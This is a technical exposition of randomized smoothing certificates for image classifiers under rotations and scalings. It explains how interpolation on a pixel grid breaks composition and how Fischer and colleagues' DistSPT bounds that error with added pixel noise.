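# Interpolation error in randomized smoothing over image rotations and scalings

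## Certificates and rotation attacks up to 2019

Randomized smoothing builds image classifiers whose answers provably stay the same when the image changes a little. The classifier makes many randomly altered copies of an image, runs an ordinary neural network on each, and returns the most common class. A theorem uses the size of the majority to calculate how far the image can change without changing the answer. The first versions dealt with small changes to individual pixel values. Since 2020, researchers have extended the technique to rotations and changes of scale, such as those caused by tilting a camera or moving it closer. Rotating a digital image requires computing new pixel values at new positions, so rotating it twice gives a slightly different picture from rotating it once by the combined angle. The simplest proof does not account for this difference, and much of the later work tries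 to bound it.

### Adversarial examples and small rotations

An adversarial example for a classifier C and an image x is an image x′ that looks the same as x to a person but receives a different label, C(x′) ≠ C(x). Because no formula defines "looks the same", most researchers instead require the difference between the two images' pixel values to be small in some norm. Examples are the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute difference.

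Two images that are close in such a norm look alike, but Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that images can also look alike when they are far apart. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees is hardly noticeable to a person, yet it can change the pixel values a lot. They measured how much such rotations reduce accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes, 32×32) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). For each test image they tried 31 evenly spaced angles between −30° and +30°, and counted the image as correct only if the classifier was right at every angle. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 71.0% on MNIST, from 92.6% to 24.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 76.0% to 45.0% on ImageNet. A single random angle reduced accuracy much less (to 75.4% on CIFAR-10), so an attacker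 has to search, but a few tries can be enough. When the attacker could also shift the image by up to a tenth of its width, the worst of ten random tries brought CIFAR-10 accuracy down to 20.1%.

Rotation can cut off the corners of a picture, but this does not explain the network's errors. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test on images with a wide black margin, so that nothing left the frame, the standard CIFAR-10 network scored even lower, at 12.4%. Robustness to pixel noise did not carry over to rotation either. A CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand small ℓ∞ changes scored 21.0% under the rotation search, slightly below the standard network's score without the margin.

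The angles that fool a network are also scattered, so a network may be right at 4°, wrong at 5° and right again at 6°. A test at 31 angles therefore cannot rule out errors at the angles between them, which is a reason to seek proofs.

### What a certificate adds

The obvious defense is to train on rotated images. This raised accuracy under the rotation search to 76.3% on CIFAR-10, but only from 45.0% to 47.3% on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image did better, reaching 81.8% on CIFAR-10 and 61.1% on ImageNet. These defenses are empirical. As Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, testing such a defense can show only that a particular attack failed to find an adversarial example. Stronger attacks later broke many such defenses.

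A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a given set changes the prediction. Some certification methods are exact: they determine for every image whether a harmful perturbation exists. Others are conservative: they either prove that none exists or decline to answer, and they may decline even when the image is safe. By 2019, exact methods that analyze the inside of a neural network had not scaled beyond about 100,000 activations, so only conservative methods were available for larger networks. Methods are usually compared by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which the method also proves that no perturbation in the stated range changes the prediction. Images on which the method declines count as failures, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy under any attack within that range.

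### The smoothing theorem for pixel noise

Start with any classifier f, the base classifier, typically a neural network. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of x, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and ask which class f returns most often over all such noisy copies. The classifier g that returns this class is the smoothed classifier. Suppose that f returns class A on the noisy copies with probability at least pA, and any other class with probability at most pB, where pA ≥ pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g then returns A for every image x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

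R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The radius grows with the noise level and with the margin by which A wins.

The proof for two classes starts from the fact that moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know only that f gives A on at least a share pA of the original cloud, so we look for the classifier that meets this condition but gives A as rarely as possible on the shifted cloud. An argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on how best to tell two distributions apart, shows that this classifier's boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ. It gives A on the shifted cloud with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), and any real network with the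 same pA gives A at least that often. This probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(pA).

Since the flat-boundary classifier is itself a possible f, nobody can enlarge the radius without knowing more about the network. Earlier guarantees for the same construction, by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Bai Li and colleagues, gave smaller radii. More important for later work, the argument assumes nothing about how f works inside, so it applies to a network of any size or design.

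If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is 2.326, Φ⁻¹(pB) is −2.326, and R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. For comparison, Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, change 100 pixels by 25 steps each on the usual 0 to 255 scale, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

In practice pA is unknown, since no one can run a network on all possible noisy copies. Instead, one draws n copies, counts how many times f returns A, and computes a lower bound on pA from the count. The standard tool is the interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For k votes out of n, their one-sided lower bound is the value of p at which the probability of k or more votes is exactly α. Any smaller p would make k or more votes less likely than α, so one rejects it, and the risk that the true pA lies below the bound is at most α. With n = 100,000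 and α = 0.001, the settings Cohen and colleagues used, it takes about 99,100 votes to claim pA ≥ 0.99.

The procedure first uses a batch of 100 copies to guess which class is A. It then counts the predictions of A on a fresh batch of 100,000, because choosing the class and estimating its share from the same draws would bias the estimate upwards. The procedure uses 1 − pA for pB, which reduces the radius to σΦ⁻¹(pA). It abstains if the lower bound on pA does not exceed one half. Because the certificate relies on sampling, there is a chance of at most 0.1% for each image that the radius is too large.

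Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the classifier labels all n copies A, the bound on pA is α^(1/n), which for these settings is 0.99993 and gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed 1.9, however robust the classifier is. This limit rises very slowly with more samples and in proportion to σ, but more noise also obscures the image. On ImageNet, accuracy on unperturbed images was 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.0, even though Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on noisy images.

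With the best σ for each radius, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. Certifying one image with ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, took 110 seconds. No other certified defense had yet worked on full-resolution ImageNet images.

### Why a rotation falls outside these radii

A small rotation can move an image a large ℓ2 distance. Suppose a grayscale image of 224×224 pixels, with its left half black and its right half white, is rotated by 2° about its centre. The edge between the halves moves sideways by 112 × tan 2°, almost 4 pixels, at the top and bottom of the frame. The old and new edges enclose two thin wedges with a combined area of about 440 pixels, and most of the pixels in them switch between black and white. Allowing for the gray pixels along the borders, the squared differences add up to about 400, so the ℓ2 distance is about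 20. This is about seventeen times the radius in the worked case, and nearly seven times the largest radius for which Cohen and colleagues report a figure on ImageNet.

This image has the strongest possible contrast but only one edge. With a tenth of the contrast, the distance would still be 2. A colour image with the same edge in all three channels would multiply the distance by √3. In *TSS*, a paper on certifying rotations and similar changes, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) conclude more generally that these transformations produce pixel distances too large for smoothing with pixel noise to be useful.

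A colour image of 224×224 pixels is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The ball of radius R around it covers every direction in that space, including an enormous number of changes that no rotation could produce, so it is a wasteful way to certify rotations. The rotations of one image form a single curve, with the angle as its only parameter. A proof about rotations needs to cover only this curve, and two methods did so before anyone applied smoothing to the angle itself.

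### Enumerating every rotated image

In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) checked every image that a rotation can produce, one by one. Their system, VeriVis, relies on nearest-neighbor interpolation for resampling (computing new pixel values after the rotation). This method moves each pixel to its rotated position and then to the closest grid point. As the angle grows, a pixel moves along a circle about the centre of the image, and its closest grid point changes only when the pixel crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. The image therefore stays constant between consecutive crossing angles, taken over all the pixels, and a finite list of angles covers every image that the rotation can produce.

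For an image with n pixels, the list has at most on the order of n² entries. For 224×224 pixels and rotations within ±2°, it has at most 95,496. VeriVis runs the network on all of them. For VGG-19, a 19-layer ImageNet network, this took 714.5 seconds per image on a laptop with one graphics card. The result is exact rather than statistical. Either every rotated image keeps its label, or VeriVis produces one that does not. On ten ImageNet images, an average of 25,308 rotations within ±2° changed VGG-19's answer.

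Like smoothing, enumeration needs only black-box access to the network, and Pei and colleagues also ran VeriVis on commercial image-recognition services. They left rotation out of those tests because it requires many queries, each of which cost money and took time. The number of queries also limits the method elsewhere. If the number of angles grows in proportion to the range, ±30° would take about three hours an image. Even at ±2°, the 100,000 images of the ImageNet test set would have taken more than two years on that laptop. The full-test-set results that Pei and colleagues report are for transformations that need less computation, such as reflection.

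Bilinear interpolation, which image software commonly uses, is a bigger obstacle to enumeration than computing time, which more hardware can reduce. It computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the four pixels around the point where it came from. The weights change continuously with the angle, so even very close angles can give slightly different images, and a finite list of angles no longer covers every possible image. Rounding pixel values to 256 levels could restore a finite list, but the list would have to include every angle at which any pixel changes level, and it would depend on the content of the image. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) calls enumeration infeasible for bilinear interpolation.

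### Enclosing the rotated images between linear bounds

If the rotated images cannot be listed, one can try to enclose them in a simpler set and prove something about the whole set. The crudest enclosure gives each pixel an interval from the lowest to the highest value it takes over the range of angles. Gagandeep Singh and colleagues certified rotations this way in 2019. The enclosure is sound but very loose, because it includes every combination of pixel values within the intervals, such as one pixel's value at −10° with its neighbor's value at +10°.

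Later that year Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the intervals with sloping lines. Their system, DeepG, computes for each pixel a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the angle, so that neighboring pixels move together as the angle changes. The difficulty is that under bilinear interpolation the true value of a pixel is a crooked curve, and the line must stay below it (or above it) at every one of infinitely many angles. DeepG gets there in steps, which are easiest to follow on the example that Balunović and colleagues work through, one pixel of an MNIST digit under rotations from 0 to π/4 radians:

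1. Sample some angles and compute the pixel there. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians the values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. Find the line that lies below all the sampled values and as close to them as possible, by linear programming. The result is 1.07 − 0.9φ, where φ is the angle. Between the samples this line may rise above the true curve, so it proves nothing yet.
3. Bound the worst such violation over the whole range. The pixel value cannot change faster than a certain rate (its Lipschitz constant), so evaluating it at the centre of a small interval limits what it can do in the rest of that interval. DeepG keeps dividing the intervals until the bound is accurate to a chosen tolerance. Here the violation is 0.08 and the tolerance 0.02.
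4. Lower the line by the sum of the two. The new line, 0.97 − 0.9φ, lies below the pixel's value at every angle in the range.

DeepG splits wide ranges into pieces and computes an enclosure for each. It passes each enclosure to DeepPoly, the verifier of Singh and colleagues, which propagates linear bounds through the network layer by layer to try to prove that the network classifies every image inside correctly. Unlike a smoothing certificate, the resulting certificate is deterministic and applies to the original network.

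For rotations within ±30° on MNIST, DeepG certified 87.8% of the images that the network classified correctly, against 7.1% with intervals. For rotations within ±10° on CIFAR-10, it also certified 87.8%, against 28.4% with intervals. Multiplying these DeepG rates by the networks' accuracies, 99.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10, gives certified accuracies of 87.01% and 62.51%. The rates come from a random sample of 100 test images for each dataset, so the second decimal means little. A better proof could add very little on CIFAR-10, because a random attack broke 10.8% of the correctly classified images, leaving only 1.4% undecided. On MNIST the attack broke none, leaving 12.2% undecided.

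These results came from small networks, with 9,618 neurons for MNIST and 45,216 for CIFAR-10. The networks were also trained to be easier to verify, combining rotated images with adversarial pixel noise. In a test with two-pixel translations on MNIST, Balunović and colleagues certified 12.0% of images for a network with standard training and 77.0% for one with the combined training.

The DeepG experiments also included larger networks, again on CIFAR-10 and only for ±2°. For a residual network with 312,000 neurons, DeepG certified 91.1% of the correctly classified images at 528 seconds each. For a version of ResNet-18 with 558,000 neurons, it certified 82.2% at 1,652 seconds each, but this network's training favoured verification so heavily that its plain accuracy was 40.2%. Computing the linear bounds on the rotated pixels took only about 25 seconds of that time. Most of the time, and much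 of the looseness, comes from propagating the enclosure through the network, because the bounds widen a little at every nonlinear layer and the widening accumulates with depth. Wider ranges of angles are also harder to certify. When Li and colleagues later ran DeepG on CIFAR-10 at ±30°, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, they obtained a certified accuracy of 10.6%.

Fischer and colleagues noted in 2020 that the relaxation methods could handle bilinear interpolation but had not scaled to ResNet-50 or ImageNet. Work on these methods has continued. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses piecewise linear bounds that follow the pixel curves more closely, and Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, move the computation to GPUs.

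Smoothing worked with ResNet-50 because it only requires counting the network's votes, and an obvious idea was to rotate each copy of the image by a random angle instead of adding random pixel noise. Engstrom and colleagues had already tried such a classifier, without a theorem. It rotated the input image by several random angles of up to 15°, shifted it slightly, and returned the most frequent label. On MNIST, voting alone lowered the standard network's accuracy under the combined search over rotations and shifts from 26.0% to 18.8%. Combined with training on the worst of ten transformations, voting reached 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet, though again only at the grid points of the search. The proof by Cohen and colleagues would work for angles in place of pixel noise if rotating by one angle and then another equaled rotating once by their sum, but this does not hold on a pixel grid.

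## Why rotations and scalings of a pixel grid do not compose

Fischer and colleagues extended the smoothing theorem from pixel noise to transformations such as rotation. Their version gives the same kind of radius, measured in degrees instead of pixel differences.

### The smoothing theorem for transformations

Write ψ(x, β) for the image x transformed with parameter β, for example rotated by β degrees. The smoothed classifier g now takes its vote over the copies ψ(x, β), with β drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. As before, pA and pB are bounds on how often the base classifier f returns the winning class A and any other class. Suppose that transforming by γ and then by β always equals transforming once by the sum:

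ψ(ψ(x, γ), β) = ψ(x, β + γ).

This property is composition. If it holds, g returns A for every transformed image ψ(x, γ) with

‖γ‖₂ < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

This is the same formula as for pixel noise, which is the special case ψ(x, β) = x + β. For rotations, γ is a single angle, and σ and the radius are both in degrees. With σ = 30°, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 15° × 2.563, or about 38°. The formula does not include the number of pixels or the ℓ2 distance between the image and its rotated copy. That distance made pixel noise useless for this purpose.

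For a single parameter and a positive γ, g classifies the transformed image ψ(x, γ) by taking a vote over the outputs of f on ψ(ψ(x, γ), β) for random β. By composition, these images are the same as ψ(x, β + γ). So the vote is over transformed copies of the original x, with the parameter following a bell curve centred on γ instead of 0. The proof uses composition only in this step, which the published version covers in half a sentence.

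The rest of the proof is the same as for pixel noise, but on a line of angles instead of a space of images. The flat boundary of the worst-case classifier becomes a single threshold, and the classifier answers A only for parameters below σΦ⁻¹(pA). Even for this classifier, A remains the most probable answer under noise as long as γ is below the radius.

This step requires composition. The bound pA describes how f behaves on images transformed once, but g votes on images transformed twice, and without composition the theorem does not relate the two.

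### Rotation and scaling in the continuous plane

Rotations compose exactly for an ideal picture, which has a brightness at every point of a continuous plane. Rotating by γ about the centre moves each point along a circle, and rotating by β then moves it along the same circle to where a single rotation by β + γ would have put it. Every rotation also has an inverse that undoes it exactly. The rotations about a point form a group.

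Scalings also form a group, but their factors multiply, so enlarging by 1.25 and then by 1.2 enlarges by 1.5. Since the theorem needs parameters that add, the natural parameter is the logarithm of the factor. A radius of 0.2 in this parameter covers factors from e^−0.2 to e^0.2, or about 0.82 to 1.22. Fischer and colleagues also use a logarithmic parameter for audio volume. Changing the volume of a recording by β decibels multiplies every sample by 10^(β/20), so two successive changes equal one change by their sum. Volume changes need no interpolation, and the only error comes from storing the result with 16 bits.

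Even in the continuous plane, transformations that combine a rotation with a shift do not compose by adding their angles and shifts. Turning a picture and then moving it to the right puts it in a different place than moving it first and then turning it, but a sum is the same in either order. Pure rotations and pure scalings do compose in the continuous plane, and stop doing so only when software computes them on a pixel grid.

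### What resampling does

A digital image stores brightness only at grid points. To rotate it, software goes through the pixels of the new image one by one, applies the inverse rotation to each pixel's coordinates, and looks up the old image at the place where this lands. Cohen and colleagues still define rotation and scaling this way in their verifier of 2026. The place is usually somewhere between four pixels. If it lies a fraction a of the way from the left pair to the right pair, and a fraction b of the way from the lower pair to the upper pair, bilinear interpolation gives the new pixel the value

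(1 − a)(1 − b) · lower left + a(1 − b) · lower right + (1 − a)b · upper left + ab · upper right.

The four weights add up to 1. At a = b = 0.5 the result is the plain average of the four pixels, and at a = b = 0 it is the value of the lower left pixel. Pixels outside the frame count as 0 (black).

Let T(x, γ) be the image that comes out of this procedure. The composition error is the difference

T(T(x, γ), β) − T(x, β + γ),

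an image resampled twice minus the same image resampled once. Fischer and colleagues call it the interpolation error. Its usual measure is its ℓ2 norm, and it depends on the image and on both parameters.

The error appears even in a single row of pixels. When the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) is shifted right by half a pixel, each new pixel lies midway between two old ones and becomes their average, which gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). A second half-pixel shift gives (0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25), whereas a single whole-pixel shift of the original row gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The two results differ by (0, 0, 0.25, −0.5, 0.25), which has an ℓ2 norm of √0.375, or about 0.61.

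The second shift cannot undo the blur from the first, because it interpolates an intermediate image that contains only averages. For two half-pixel shifts, the error at each pixel is (p − 2q + r)/4, where p, q and r are the values of the original at that position and at the next two to the left. This is zero wherever brightness changes linearly, so double resampling causes little error in smooth areas and the error concentrates on edges and fine texture. At a sharp vertical edge between black and white, two pixels in each row are wrong by 0.25. In a grayscale image with 224 rows, this gives an error with an ℓ2 norm of about 5.3, which is larger than any radius that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified for pixel noise on ImageNet.

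Rotation behaves the same way. Suppose we rotate a 3×3 image counterclockwise by 45° twice, where only the pixel to the right of the centre is bright. A single 90° rotation would move the bright pixel directly above the centre.

| Pixel | Original | After one turn of 45° | After two turns of 45° | After one turn of 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of centre | 1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Upper right corner | 0 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0 |
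| Above centre | 0 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Upper left corner | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Left of centre | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |

The remaining four pixels stay at 0 throughout. After two turns, the pixel above the centre has a brightness of 0.38 instead of 1, and the ℓ2 norm of the error is about 0.65. A larger frame would not reduce the error. The part of the missing brightness that left the frame would instead land one pixel too high, and the error would be about 0.68.

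Li and colleagues show the effect by rotating a photograph once by 30° and, separately, rotating the same photograph twice by 15°. The two results look very similar but are not identical.

### Where the error comes from

Averaging is one source of the composition error. Copying the nearest pixel instead avoids the blur, but not the error. Two successive shifts of the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) by 0.4 of a pixel leave it unchanged, because the nearest pixel is still the old one each time. A single shift by 0.8 moves the bright pixel by one place. The error is √2, or about 1.41, which is more than twice the error in the example with averaging.

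Rotation with nearest-pixel rules can also destroy information. Hannusch and Pethő (2021), in *Rotation on the Digital Plane*, rotated the points of a grid and rounded both coordinates down. They proved that for every angle other than a multiple of 90°, some neighbouring points end up in the same place while other places stay empty. No later rotation can separate two pixels that have been merged. Nouvel and Rémila, in *Incremental and Transitive Discrete Rotations*, describe a simulation of the solar system in which rounding errors accumulated from one rotation to the next, causing it to predict that the Earth would collide with the Sun in less than ten years. They add that programmers have known for decades to avoid composing rotations.

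Rounding also affects the brightness values. Image files usually store each value in 8 bits, as one of 256 levels, so saving an image changes each value by up to half a level, or 1/510 on a scale from 0 to 1. Together, these changes can reach an ℓ2 norm of 0.76 for a 224×224 colour image and 0.11 for a CIFAR-10 image. Fischer and colleagues include this rounding in all their error estimates.

The image border is a much bigger problem. Rotating a square photograph by 30° pushes about 15% of its area out of the frame at the corners. Rotating it back leaves black triangles there, even though the angles add up to 0° and a single rotation by 0° changes nothing.

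Scaling an image loses content in either direction. Enlarging it by a factor of 2 within a fixed frame pushes three quarters of it outside the frame, and shrinking it again does not bring this back. Shrinking first keeps everything inside the frame but destroys detail. A row of alternating white and black pixels, shrunk to half its length, can turn into uniform gray, since every new pixel falls between a white one and a black one. Enlarging the row again leaves it gray. A row that starts with black instead of white turns into the same gray, so no procedure can recover the original from the result.

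For untreated images, the largest composition errors that Fischer and colleagues recorded under rotation were 2.51 on MNIST, 18.17 on CIFAR-10 and 75.69 on ImageNet. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures come from computed upper bounds, so the true errors may be lower. MNIST digits sit on a black background and lose almost nothing at the corners, so the border cannot account for much of the MNIST error. It may contribute more on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, because photographs rarely have black corners.

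### Transformations that do compose

A quarter turn of a square image maps every grid point exactly onto a grid point, so it only rearranges the pixels. Four quarter turns restore the original, and a quarter turn before or after any other rotation adds no error. This helps little with certification, which has to cover all the angles in between.

Shifting an image by whole pixels needs no interpolation, but it leaves a gap at one edge. If the software fills the gap with black pixels, shifts do not compose, because a column that has left the frame does not return when the image moves back. Shifts compose exactly if the columns that leave on one side re-enter on the other, because this only rearranges the pixels.

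Shifts with reflection padding, which fills the gap with a mirror image of the neighbouring pixels, do not compose exactly, although Li and colleagues state that they do. Shifting a row of four pixels (a, b, c, d) to the right by one place gives (b, a, b, c), and a second shift gives (a, b, a, b), whereas a single shift by two places gives (c, b, a, b). The results differ only near the edge, but Li and colleagues' smoothing certificates for shifts require exact composition, so they are strictly valid only if the pixels wrap around. The number of whole-pixel shifts is finite, so one can simply check them all, as Li and colleagues mention for black padding.

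Adding a constant to an image's brightness leaves every pixel in place, and these shifts compose exactly until values hit black or white. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter, and they exclude rotation and scaling because of interpolation. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) also notes that transformations that compose in theory do not in practice because of rounding and interpolation.

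### Two kinds of guarantee

The failure of composition also changes what a certificate for a received image means. With pixel noise, such a certificate can cover the original image even though it is unknown. Suppose someone adds a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ < r to an image x, and the classifier receives only x′ = x + δ. If one can prove that the classifier's answer stays the same everywhere within distance r of x′, then it is the same at x, because x lies within that distance.

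Suppose the classifier receives x′ = T(x, γ), the image x rotated by an unknown angle γ of at most 10°, and we can prove that its answer for x′ stays the same under every further rotation by up to 10°. In the continuous plane, rotating x′ by −γ would recover x. On a grid, it produces an image that only resembles x. In the 3×3 example, rotating the image by 45° and then back leaves the bright pixel at 0.38 instead of 1. The proof therefore does not cover x, and the network may classify x differently from x′.

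Fischer and colleagues therefore distinguish two guarantees. A distributional guarantee is a certified accuracy measured on clean test images, which should hold on average for new images of the same kind. An individual guarantee is a proof that the classifier gives the particular image it received, which may already have been transformed, the same answer as the unseen original.

If composition held, the theorem would provide both kinds of guarantee, since one could apply it to x′ as well as to x. The two earlier approaches to certifying rotations, enumeration and linear bounds, provide only the distributional kind. They start from the clean image and cover its rotated versions. If they started from a rotated image, they would cover further rotations of that image, which do not include the original.

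A distributional guarantee is enough to compare two classifiers on a benchmark, but not to decide whether to trust the answer for a particular photograph, because it does not establish whether that photograph belongs to the certified share.

### Using the theorem without a correction

Fischer and colleagues tested how much the composition error matters in practice using BaseSPT, which smooths over random rotations or shifts and ignores the error. They present it as a defense without a guarantee. For rotations, they used networks with no special training and took a vote over each network's predictions on 1,000 randomly rotated copies of each image, with σ = 30°. To produce the test images, they tried 100 random angles between −30° and +30° and kept the one that gave the base network the highest loss. They did this three times for each of 1,000 images.

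On these 3,000 images, BaseSPT raised accuracy from 73% to 99% on MNIST, from 26% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and from 56% to 76% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure equals the base network's accuracy on unrotated images. The method took about one second per image on the two small datasets and 5.4 seconds on ImageNet. For shifts of up to four pixels in each direction on MNIST, accuracy rose from 3% to only 53%. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy under attack, because the attack picked the worst angles for the base network rather than for the smoothed classifier.

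A defense can work well even if its radii are invalid, so Fischer and colleagues checked the radii separately. For 30 images from each dataset, they computed the radius from the theorem as if rotations composed. They then rotated each image by random angles within its radius and looked for a change in the smoothed classifier's prediction, since a single change shows that the radius is wrong. Their text gives the number of rotations per image as 100, but the caption of the results table gives it as 30.

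On CIFAR-10, where the median radius was 19°, they found violations for 14 of the 30 images. Sampling error cannot explain so many, since one would expect fewer than one at a 1% risk of error per image, the level they used in their other experiments. Shifts gave the same count of 14 on CIFAR-10. The other datasets had far fewer violations under rotation, with one each on ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and none on MNIST or a set of German traffic signs. Low resolution alone does not explain the CIFAR-10 result, since the traffic signs were also 32×32 pixels. A count of zero does not show that the radii are valid, because the test looked at only a few random angles for 30 images.

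A control experiment suggests that repeated resampling causes the violations. After Fischer and colleagues retrained the networks on images with blacked-out corners, 10 of 30 CIFAR-10 images still had violations. They then kept the same images and angles but replaced the two successive rotations, by γ and then by β, with a single rotation of the original by β + γ. All the violations disappeared, as the theorem predicts when each image is resampled only once.

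The control works only because the experimenters had the original images and knew γ. A classifier in use has only an image that has already been resampled, and it has to resample that image again to collect its votes. A valid certificate therefore needs an upper bound on the resulting error.

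## 2020: tolerating the error by adding pixel noise

The composition error is a change in pixel values, and the original smoothing theorem already certifies classifiers against small changes of that kind. Fischer and colleagues therefore combined both theorems in a method called DistSPT. Pixel noise makes a classifier insensitive to the composition error, and a vote over random rotations then makes it insensitive to the angle. SPT stands for smoothing over parameterized transformations, and "Dist" refers to the distributional guarantee.

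### Two layers of smoothing

The method uses three classifiers, each built on the one before:

- The base classifier f is an ordinary neural network.
- The inner classifier h smooths f with pixel noise of standard deviation σδ.
- The outer classifier g smooths h over rotations by random angles β with standard deviation σγ.

The theorem for rotations would apply to g if h gave the same answer for an image resampled twice as for the same image resampled once:

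h(T(T(x, γ), β)) = h(T(x, β + γ)) for all β and γ.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev call this property interpolation invariance. The two images still differ, but the vote depends only on h's outputs, so one image can replace the other in the proof step that used composition.

Pixel noise provides the invariance if the composition error is small enough. Suppose that

‖T(T(x, γ), β) − T(x, β + γ)‖₂ ≤ E.

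If h has a certified radius of at least E around the image resampled once, it must give the same class to the image resampled twice. The radius of h is σδΦ⁻¹(pA), where pA is the share of noisy copies that f assigns to the winning class A, so the condition is

σδΦ⁻¹(pA) ≥ E, or equivalently pA ≥ Φ(E/σδ).

No real network meets this condition for every rotated copy of every image. The procedure therefore counts an angle as a vote for A only if h returns A with a radius of at least E. It treats abstentions and smaller radii as wrong answers. To certify an image x, it goes through these steps:

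1. Guess the class A from a preliminary batch of copies with both random rotations and pixel noise.
2. Draw a random angle β and rotate x by it.
3. Add noise to the rotated image thousands of times, run f on every noisy copy, and compute a lower bound on the share of A.
4. Convert this bound into a radius, and count the angle as a vote for A if the radius is at least E.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for all the sampled angles, compute a lower bound on the share of votes for A, and convert it into a radius in degrees.

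An angle is called good if it produces a vote for A in step 4. The procedure estimates how often random angles around 0° are good. By the rotation theorem, good angles remain the majority after an attacker rotates x by γ, if γ is below the radius. At each good angle, g processes an image that has been resampled twice, but that image is within E of the image resampled once, so h still returns A.

### Allowing the bound to fail occasionally

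It is hard to compute a tight E that holds for all β and γ, so Fischer and colleagues let the bound fail for a small share ρE of the random angles. Let Γ be the range of angles open to the attacker, for example −30° to 30°. The requirement on E is then

P( max over γ in Γ of ‖T(T(x, γ), β) − T(x, β + γ)‖₂ ≤ E ) ≥ 1 − ρE,

where the probability is over β. The attacker chooses γ, so the bound has to hold for the worst γ. The attacker does not choose β, because the classifier draws it after receiving the image, so a few bad values of β do little harm.

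For a bad β, h may return any class. In the worst case, all these answers go against A, which changes the share of any class by at most ρE. The corrected radius is

r = (σγ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA − ρE) − Φ⁻¹(pB + ρE)),

where pA and pB now refer to the votes of h over random angles. With pB = 1 − pA, this is σγΦ⁻¹(pA − ρE). The loss is small. For σγ = 30°, pA = 0.95 and ρE = 0.001, the radius falls from 49.3° to 49.1°. Since E covers only attacker angles in Γ, the certificate ends at the edge of Γ even if r is larger.

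Three estimates can go wrong by chance: the inner radii, the test of E, and the share of votes in the outer layer. In the corrected experiments, Fischer, Baader and Vechev allow a 0.5% risk for all the inner radii of an image together, 0.1% for the test of E and 0.4% for the outer vote. Each certificate therefore holds with 99% confidence. With 200 angles per image, the risk for each inner radius must be only 0.0025%, which requires many noisy copies.

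### What the two layers require

On CIFAR-10, E is 0.55 and the pixel noise σδ is 0.3, so E/σδ is 1.83. Since Φ(1.83) is about 0.967, f has to give the same class to at least 96.7% of the noisy copies of a rotated image. The procedure estimates this share from 15,000 copies, so about 97.2% of them must get that class to establish the 96.7% minimum. Doubling the noise to 0.6 would lower the requirement to 82%, but the network would have to recognize much noisier images.

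The requirement is stricter on ImageNet. With E = 1.20 and σδ = 0.5, the share must be at least 99.2%. The procedure uses only 2,500 noisy ImageNet copies for each angle, so no more than five of them may receive a different label. With E = 1.35, the same noise would not work, because the procedure could prove an inner radius of only 1.34 even if all 2,500 copies agreed. In this setting the experiments used σδ = 0.55, which raises the limit to 1.47.

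Sampling also limits the outer radius. On MNIST, g uses 200 random angles with σγ = 30°. If all 200 votes go to A, the lower bound on pA is 0.004^(1/200), or 0.973. Subtracting ρE = 0.001 gives 0.972, so the maximum radius is 30° × 1.907, or about 57.2°. This was the median radius in the MNIST experiment, so the number of samples rather than the network limited at least half of the radii. Each of the 200 angles takes 10,000 noisy copies, so one image requires two million network calls.

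Using fewer angles saves time but requires a larger share of the votes for the same radius. With 50 angles, the largest possible radius is about 37.5°, and a radius of 30° requires at least 49 of the 50 votes. With 200 angles, 182 votes are enough for 30°. An image for which 95% of angles are good would therefore usually reach 30° with 200 angles but often miss it with 50.

### Finding E

The certificate depends on E, which has to bound the error for the worst angle an attacker could choose. Fischer and colleagues compute this bound with interval arithmetic, using the same kind of pixel intervals as the earliest rotation certificates.

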